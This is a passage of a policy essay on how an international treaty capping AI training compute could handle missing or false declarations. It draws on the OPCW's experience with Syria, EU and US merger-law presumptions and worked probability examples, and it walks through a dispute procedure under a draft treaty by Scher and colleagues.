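Syria submitted a declaration, but large parts of it were missing. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 and declared a stockpile and 27 production facilities. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that all the declared facilities and all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 have since been destroyed. The OPCW had certified only the destruction of what Syria declared, as Al-Bab (2025), a website about the Arab world, points out, but some people concluded that Syria had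 no chemical weapons left.

Bashar al-Assad's government amended its chemical weapons declaration 20 times without satisfying the inspectors, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). The OPCW has raised 26 issues with the declaration since 2014 and resolved seven. Al-Bab acknowledges that some early omissions may have been unintentional. But by 2016 the OPCW's director-general was complaining that many of Syria's answers were "not scientifically or technically plausible", and that new information often raised new questions.

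In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to resolve the issues and to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities used for three chemical attacks in March 2017. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the member states suspended several of its rights under the Convention. The demand also covered the attacks, so the suspension was a penalty for more than gaps in the declaration.

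After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors look further. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now has information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these other locations, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

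Syria then added 42 of the bombs to its declaration. Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, reports that the OPCW verified their destruction in August, its first such verification for declared weapons in Syria since 2014. In early November an OPCW team identified what it believes is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons. Later that month Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, as Shatta (2026) reports in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*. Both reports come from the Syrian state news agency.

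So the inference from Assad's silence was at least partly correct. A presumption that each unexplained gap was a hidden weapon might have allowed member states to act before 2021, but it wouldn't have led anyone to the bombs, which inspectors found only after the government changed.

A presumption can also fall on the wrong people, as in Syria. The country's obligations continued after the change of government, so the new authorities inherited a false declaration. They have handed over boxes of old documents and helped inspectors reach the sites, but they don't know everything their predecessors did. At one site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The argument that the accused has the evidence fails here, and it would also fail for a company that bought a data centre and later learned that the previous owner had trained undeclared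 models there.

### Lighter presumptions in EU and merger law

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. A developer that wants to show otherwise must both produce evidence and persuade the European Commission. If the Commission finds the developer's arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification.

The EU AI Act's presumption seems fair, partly because a developer wrongly subject to it only has to do some extra safety work. The amount of compute triggers the presumption. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the developer for not reporting it, but the missing notice doesn't count as evidence that the model is especially dangerous.

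American merger law separates the failure to file from the legality of the merger even more sharply. Companies that fail to file face daily penalties, but an agency that wants to block or undo a merger still has to prove that the merger may substantially lessen competition. Edwards Lifesciences' settlement over its unreported deal, for example, was separate from the case the FTC had to win in court to stop the company's next purchase.

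American courts presume harm when a merger would give one company a very large share of a concentrated market. The companies then have to produce evidence against that presumption, but the government still has to persuade the court that the merger is harmful. The presumption depends on a fact that makes harm likely, and a missed filing deadline is much weaker evidence of harm.

### How strongly silence points to a violation

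A missing declaration is stronger evidence of wrongdoing when innocent developers rarely fail to declare. The example below shows the calculation, using invented inputs.

Suppose there are 1,000 training runs that everyone agrees were above the declaration threshold, and that 100 of them broke the cap while 900 stayed under it. Suppose also that developers declare 90% of the runs that stayed under the cap and 20% of the runs that broke it, giving false totals for the runs that broke it. The undeclared runs then include 90 that stayed under the cap and 80 that broke it, so 47% of undeclared runs are violations of the cap.

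The general rule is that one multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two groups' chances of staying silent:

odds after silence = odds before × (share of violators who stay silent ÷ share of compliant developers who stay silent)

This gives odds of 1/9 × 0.8/0.1, or 8 to 9, which is again a probability of 47%. A declaration lowers the probability of a violation from 10% to about 2%, because only 20 of the 830 declared runs are violations.

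| Invented scenario | Compliant developers who declare | Violators who declare | Violation probability after silence | After a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, well-known line | 90% | 20% | 47% | 2% |
| Line too low or unclear | 50% | 20% | 15% | 4% |
| Violators routinely file false totals | 90% | 80% | 18% | 9% |

Even in the most favourable scenario, a developer that declares nothing is slightly more likely to have stayed under the cap than to have broken it. A missing declaration is a good reason to investigate, but if the rules presumed a breach and required the developer to prove otherwise, that presumption would be wrong more often than right on these numbers.

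If only half of the compliant developers declare, 450 innocent runs go undeclared along with the 80 guilty ones, and a missing declaration raises the probability of guilt only from 10% to 15%. A very low declaration threshold could weaken the inference this much by bringing in many small developers who don't know they have to file. Unclear counting rules also weaken it, because a developer that honestly left out its synthetic data looks the same as one that is hiding a run.

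The last row of the table is closest to Syria's case. A government that knows a missing declaration looks suspicious will file one, so fewer violators stay silent and a declaration becomes weaker evidence of compliance. The treaty body can limit this only by checking declarations well enough to make lying riskier than filing nothing.

The probability that an undeclared run broke the cap also depends on how common violations are. If only 1% of all runs broke the cap, a missing declaration in the first scenario would raise that probability to 7.5%. Hidden runs also affect the result. If investigators find every innocent undeclared run but only half of the undeclared runs that broke the cap, because violators hide them, the probability that a discovered run broke the cap falls from 47% to 31%.

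Sending a reminder takes little effort and makes silence stronger evidence of a violation. Suppose the treaty body writes to all 170 silent developers, and 80 of the 90 compliant ones then file, but only 10 of the 80 violators do. Of the 80 developers still silent, 70 are violators, or 88%. Ignoring a direct question is much more suspicious than missing a deadline, so if a treaty attaches a presumption to silence at all, it should do so only after a reminder.

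Other evidence can be combined in the same way. If 90% of violators would refuse to show their logs and only 20% of compliant developers would, a refusal multiplies the odds of a violation by 4.5. In the first scenario, silence followed by a refusal gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. But this works only if silence and refusal are independent within each group, and they often won't be. A military laboratory that kept an innocent run secret for security reasons would refuse to show its logs for the same reasons, so its refusal adds almost no evidence. The Corfu judgment was persuasive largely because the result of the experiment on the coast didn't depend on Albania's diplomatic behaviour.

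### The draft treaty's presumption about superintelligence

Under Article II of the draft by Scher and colleagues, AI development is presumed to be aimed at creating superintelligence if the work both lacks explicit authorisation from the treaty body and violates the limits in Article IV, which covers training.

| Run (FLOP) | Authorised | Violates the Article IV limits | Presumption applies |
|---|---|---|---|
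| 9 × 10^21, undeclared | No, and it needs no approval | No | No |
| 5 × 10^23, undeclared | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| 1.5 × 10^24, undeclared | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1.5 × 10^24, medical model with special permission | Yes | No, because of the exception | No |

The second row is unclear because Article IV contains both bans and a duty to report. If "limits" means only the bans, the presumption applies only to runs over a cap. It would then not help the rival in the hidden-cluster case, who would first have to prove that the run exceeded a cap, which is the point in dispute. If "limits" includes the duty to report and get approval, a doctoral student who used 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP without filing would count as trying to build a superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The narrow reading fits the word "limits" better, and it is hard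 to believe the drafters wanted the broad one.

On either reading, the presumption concerns what the developer was trying to do, not how much compute it used. Article I bans any attempt to develop superintelligence, so a developer that exceeds a compute limit by a few percent would also breach the treaty's main rule. The consequences could be serious, because the draft's enforcement plan includes disrupting the development of superintelligence if necessary.

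The case for the presumption is that an accuser could almost never prove a developer's aim directly. A developer can always say it wanted a better chatbot, and the training code for a chatbot may look the same as the code for something much more ambitious. Several leading AI companies have openly said they want to build systems that surpass people at everything. The draft also assumes that nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence. If that is right, it makes sense to worry about the act rather than the motive. Developers can easily comply by staying below the cap or asking for permission.

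The case against the presumption is that it is often false. Developers had already trained dozens of models above the proposed cap by mid-2025, and none of them was a superintelligence. Some of those developers wanted to build one, but others were making ordinary commercial products. A company that breaks the cap to save money on a translation model deserves a penalty for breaking the cap. Treating the violation as an attempt to destroy humanity would make the penalty harder to defend and might deter the company's government from reporting it. The draft also requires no evidence of intent for such a grave charge, although the Corfu judgment required more certainty for graver charges.

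Article II also doesn't mention any way to rebut the presumption. It says the aim "shall be assumed", which a tribunal could read as final. If the drafters want it to be final, it would be simpler to make unauthorised training above the cap a grave breach whatever the motive. That would give them nearly the same deterrent without requiring a tribunal to declare something that may be untrue. If they want a presumption the accused can rebut, they should say so and specify what evidence would be enough.

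For the hidden cluster, a more modest rule seems better. Once the rival has shown that the run passed 10^22 FLOP and nobody declared it, the government would have to produce evidence of the run's total compute. If it produced nothing, or refused access after a reminder, the tribunal could treat the run as above the cap. If it produced credible evidence, the rival would still have to persuade the tribunal that the run exceeded the cap.

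The rival should still have to prove that the developer exceeded the cap, because a missing declaration weakens even an innocent developer's defence. A developer that declared a run near the cap would have sealed hashes to show that nobody had changed its logs, while one that forgot to declare has only ordinary records, which it could have altered. If it had to prove that it stayed under the cap, it would often fail because it lacked a declaration, which is also why it was accused.

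Small developers could usually defend themselves more easily. Sixteen H100s running at full speed for six months, even in a fast 8-bit format, perform only about 5 × 10^23 operations, half the cap. A developer with that many chips could answer the accusation without training logs by showing when it bought them and that it had rented no others.

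## Settling a dispute over a run near the cap

A developer with thousands of chips has no such simple defence. Suppose 2,048 H100s ran for 12 days under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek trained V3 on the same number of a related chip. At peak speed, the H100s could have performed 2.1 × 10^24 operations. At the usual utilisation of 20% to 60%, they would have performed between 4.2 × 10^23 and 1.26 × 10^24. The run broke the cap if utilisation was above 47.6%, so a rival government that knows only the chips and the dates can't tell whether it was legal.

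The next step in a dispute depends on whether the developer had to declare the run and whether it did. There is little research on this. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question of how signatories resolve disputes to others, though they think the answer helps determine whether enforcement can work in practice.

### If nobody had to declare the run

Without a duty to declare, the two governments would disagree about utilisation and possibly much else, because they would have no earlier record of the model's size or training data. The developer would hold nearly all the evidence. If every utilisation between 20% and 60% were equally likely, there would be a 31% chance that the run broke the cap, which would justify questions but not an accusation.

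If the developer hands over the finished model's files, an expert panel could start by counting the parameters. A run that produced a model with 20 billion parameters would have broken the cap only if it processed more than 8.3 trillion tokens, but nobody can determine the number of tokens from the finished model.

The panel could also measure how fast a model of this size trains on these chips. Processing 8.3 trillion tokens in 12 days would require each chip to handle about 3,900 tokens per second. If good engineers can't come close to that speed, the run was almost certainly legal, whatever the logs show. If they can reach it, the panel has learned only that a breach was possible.

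The developer might explain a low utilisation by saying that chips kept breaking down, but that wouldn't account for much. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures every three hours during the training of Llama 3 lowered utilisation by only about 1%. The number format matters far more. The peak speed of an H100 doubles in an 8-bit format, so the same run would break the cap at a utilisation of only 24%. The developer did not have to record which format it used.

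Interim measures should do little harm to an innocent developer and be easy to reverse. In this case, the developer could keep its logs and saved copies of the model, and deposit sealed duplicates with the treaty body. It could also delay releasing the parameters for download until the panel reports, since nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Switching off the chips would be unfair to a developer that followed every rule about records and is more likely innocent than guilty.

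### If the developer declared it in advance

Now suppose the developer declared 20 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens before training began. The total is 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 34%. The rival can no longer make its case by assuming 60% utilisation. It has to argue that a particular figure in the declaration is false. For a model of this size, it would have to claim that the run processed at least 39% more tokens than declared.

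The treaty body holds the declaration and, if it uses the short form described earlier, a sealed hash of each day's logs. The developer holds the logs. The panel can check that the logs match the hashes and record about 500 billion tokens a day. But as *SciCheck* points out, statistics alone can't show that anyone carried out the computation, so the panel should also rerun part of it. Rerunning 1% would take about three hours on the original cluster. Each government could supply a secret number, and the panel could combine the numbers to choose the segments, so that neither side controlled the choice.

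The speed test is much more useful with a declaration, because the panel can compare the result with a specific amount of work. The panel runs the declared code on the same type of chips and works out how long training on 6 trillion tokens should have taken.

| Tokens per second per chip | Days needed for 6 trillion tokens | Days unaccounted for | Total if training filled all 12 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
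| 2,830 | 12.0 | 0 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| 3,400 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 8.7 × 10^23 |
| 4,000 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 1.02 × 10^24 |

If the code runs at 2,830 tokens per second, the declared training took all 12 days, leaving no time for anything else. At 3,400, the developer has to explain two days, but the run stayed under the cap even if the developer spent them on hidden training. The developer could have broken the cap only if the code runs at about 3,900 or above.

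None of this needs on-chip meters or cryptographic proofs, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says don't yet exist at the necessary standard. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access to a data centre can often substitute for missing technology. That seems right for this dispute, as long as the panel can enter the data centre.

If the run is still under way, the fairest interim rule is probably to let it continue until the rival's highest plausible estimate of the compute used reaches the cap. At 60% utilisation, that would be after nine and a half days. The developer would then save a checkpoint and pause. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's prices, each day of pause would cost roughly $60,000. If the run has already finished, the developer should be able to use the model while the panel works, because the evidence so far supports the developer's position.

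### If the developer ignored a duty to declare

If the run was undeclared, the rival has two claims to prove. The easier one is that the developer should have declared the run. The chips would have passed 10^22 FLOP even at an average of 0.5% of their peak speed. At 34%, they would have passed it in four hours.

The developer can still say that the chips were running a finished model for users, not training a new one. Scher and colleagues note that, with the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. The developer's account is therefore plausible if the cluster has only slow connections. If the connections are fast, the developer could have trained a model there, but the panel would need traffic records, a witness or the new model itself to show that it did.

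The claim that the run broke the cap is harder to settle. The panel has the same tests it would have without a declaration rule, and again has no sealed logs. But if the tests are inconclusive, the accused government can lose the case under the modest rule suggested earlier just by producing no evidence of the run's total compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions a second option, making a refusal to cooperate a breach in itself. This is safer when a government has an innocent reason for secrecy, because the tribunal can penalise the refusal without guessing the motive.

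Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the cluster itself would also be evidence, because it is far above the 16-chip limit for unmonitored groups. If an undeclared run used 2,048 chips, either the monitoring failed or someone hid the cluster, which is another breach. A rival could easily have missed the cluster because it would draw about 2 megawatts, and many data centres draw a similar amount or more. Koopmanschap and Barten collect figures that put the number drawing more than 1 megawatt somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 worldwide.

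Stricter interim measures are fair here, because the developer's silence created much of the uncertainty. If the run is still going, it should stop. The treaty body could take sealed copies of the model and all records, monitor the chips, and bar anyone from using the model until the panel reports. These measures need a time limit, perhaps 30 days unless the developer is obstructing the panel. Otherwise a rival could keep the model out of use by dragging out the inquiry.

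### The declared run on the draft treaty's timetable

Articles X and XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues set out how a dispute would proceed. The Executive Council, which makes the main decisions, initially consists of the United States and China.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Start | The complaining state notifies the accused state, the head of the treaty body and the Council |
| 36 hours | The accused state acknowledges the complaint |
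| 5 days | The accused state provides clarification |
| None | The Council shares information, holds closed technical sessions or approves a challenge inspection |
| 24 hours after the Council calls for an inspection | The accused state grants access to the site |
| None | The Council decides whether there was a breach |

Suppose a rival complains on day 6 of the declared run. The acknowledgement is due halfway through day 7 and the clarification on day 11. If the Council approved an inspection the same day, inspectors would get access on day 12, just as training ended. If the rival's guess of 60% were right, the run would have crossed the cap a day and a half before the clarification was due.

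The drafters chose five days because the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten-day limit seemed too slow for AI, and they accept that even five may be too long. They hope the process is quick enough that states will wait for a ruling before acting themselves. But the most important steps have no deadline. The draft also gives no explicit power to pause a run over a dispute about its size. A rule allowing the run to continue until the rival's estimate reaches the cap would fill this gap, and would be less disruptive than the draft's power to have unverified chips switched off.

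An honest developer should find the clarification easy. By day 6 it has logs covering about 3 trillion tokens, and the treaty body already has the hashes. The American and Chinese governments could check the declared figures before complaining. Any other government might complain without having seen the declaration, and the Council could end many such disputes in a day by showing the complaining government the relevant figures.

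If the Council approves an inspection, the accused and the accuser must both accept the inspectors. The treaty body keeps lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent long arguments over whom to choose. A country can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit, so the Council has some reason to save them for serious cases.

### If the United States or China is the accused

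Council decisions need consensus, and each member can also veto the treaty body's decisions. If China accused the United States of breaking the cap, the United States could block the inspection and presumably the finding of a breach. It could also veto an order to switch off the chips. A close ally of either country might get the same protection.

The veto does much less harm if the run was declared. China's inspectors would have approved the run on site, and China would have had a copy of the declaration before the dispute began. The United States could stop the Council from drawing a conclusion, but China would still have that evidence.

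An undeclared American run would be much harder to deal with, because China could not get inspectors into the site and would have to rely on its intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers. If a state has credible evidence of work aimed at superintelligence, Article XII lets it take "protective actions" against that work, including cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes. The Council reviews such actions, but the state that took them could veto a finding against itself. The draft therefore gives the two most powerful members fairly good evidence about each other's declared runs, but almost no peaceful way to settle an accusation about a hidden one.

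The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. That rule can't work on a council of two, because neither member could vote. A compute treaty could instead make inspections automatic on request, up to the yearly limit, and let an expert panel publish its factual findings without the Council's approval.

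Scher and colleagues give the two countries this much power because they think no agreement is viable without both. They are probably right that neither country would let an outside body decide whether it had broken the treaty. Accepting inspectors and a published report would be a smaller concession, since each government would still decide how to respond.

### Does the argument only move to the lower line?

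The main objection to a declaration threshold is that it doesn't solve the measurement problem and moves the dispute from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22. Governments that can't agree whether a run used 9 × 10^23 or 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP will be no better at telling 9 × 10^21 from 1.1 × 10^22.

This is correct as a point about measurement. Running 24 H100s for 12 days at 20% to 60% utilisation takes between 4.9 × 10^21 and 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. An outsider can't tell whether the developer had to declare that run, just as they can't tell whether the run on 2,048 chips was legal.

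But much less depends on whether the small run should have been declared. Even on the highest estimate, it used 1.5% of the compute allowed by the cap and cost perhaps $15,000. If the developer was wrong, it failed to file a declaration, whereas a developer that is wrong about the cap has trained a model that the treaty bans, and its rivals may respond with sanctions or worse. Few governments would use one of their 20 yearly inspections of a rival to find out whether a project with 24 chips should have filed.

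A developer near the declaration threshold can also avoid a dispute by declaring whenever it is in doubt. It can then train as planned after filing a page or two, whereas a developer in doubt near the cap can only be safe by training less. A treaty could let developers that misjudged a small run file late for a small fee. The remaining disputes would mostly involve developers that had decided not to file, which are the developers the treaty body most needs to know about.

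This reply weakens as declaring a run becomes more burdensome, and it is much weaker if the developer has to wait for permission, as in Scher and colleagues' draft. The developer with 24 chips would then need written approval from two foreign governments for a $15,000 experiment, which would give it a strong reason to insist that its total was 9 × 10^21.

A hostile government could also complain about missing forms for dozens of small runs just to embarrass a rival or tie up its officials. A fixed scale of minor penalties would make this less rewarding. It would also help if the treaty said that a late form for a small run can't justify protective actions.

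### Disputes that a declaration doesn't prevent

A government could still file a false declaration. Suppose the developer declares 6 trillion tokens but trains on 8.5 trillion, which takes 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer would be foolish to lie about the number of parameters, because the panel can count them in the finished model. To hide the extra tokens, the developer has to forecast low utilisation before the run and seal false logs every day. When the panel arrives, the developer has to hand over code that processes 2,830 tokens per second, though the real code processed 4,000.

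*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists two unsolved problems that bear on this trick: detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun, and estimating the highest utilisation a given job could reach on a given cluster. Until researchers solve them, the panel's best approach may be to have its own engineers try to speed up the code. If they get it to 4,000 tokens per second within a week, the developer has to explain why it used 12 days of chip time when it needed eight and a half. The speedup would be strong evidence but not proof, because the developer might simply have been careless.

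The parties can also agree on every fact and still disagree about which operations count. Setting synthetic data aside, suppose the developer repeats the whole forward pass to save memory. The chips then perform 9.6 × 10^23 operations in the declared run instead of 7.2 × 10^23. The European Commission doesn't count this repeated work, but Scher and colleagues' draft definition covers the total number of operations, which seems to include it. The declared run is legal either way, but with 6.5 trillion tokens it would total 7.8 × 10^23 operations under the Commission's rule and 1.04 × 10^24 under the draft's, which would put it over the cap.

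More evidence can't resolve a disagreement about the rule. A declaration can reveal the disagreement before training starts, when the treaty body can issue a ruling and the developer can still shorten the run, but only if the form asks about the disputed practice. Better records can help establish the facts in some of these disputes. Liu and Sharma's system lets a checker find out whether a particular text was in the training data. A rival with a sample of the suspected synthetic data could use the system to show that the developer trained on that data, but not how much computation went into producing it.

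Finally, a developer can declare a run honestly and still exceed the cap. The declared run adds about 6 × 10^22 FLOP a day, so it would cross the cap if it lasted 17 days instead of 12. An automatic stop should prevent this, but the stop can fail or engineers can override it. The advance declaration is then good evidence that the developer didn't plan the breach, but the developer still has a model trained with more compute than the cap allows.

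If a developer exceeds the cap by accident, a sensible remedy would be to make it delete the final model and go back to its last checkpoint from below the cap. The developer would lose a few hours or days of training, so the penalty would roughly match the excess. Scher and colleagues' draft lists tougher responses, such as sanctions and giving up hardware, but not this one. However, nobody could be sure that the developer had deleted every copy. The treaty body could record a fingerprint of the deleted model's parameters and treat any later use of the model as a deliberate breach, but the developer could change the fingerprint with a little more training.
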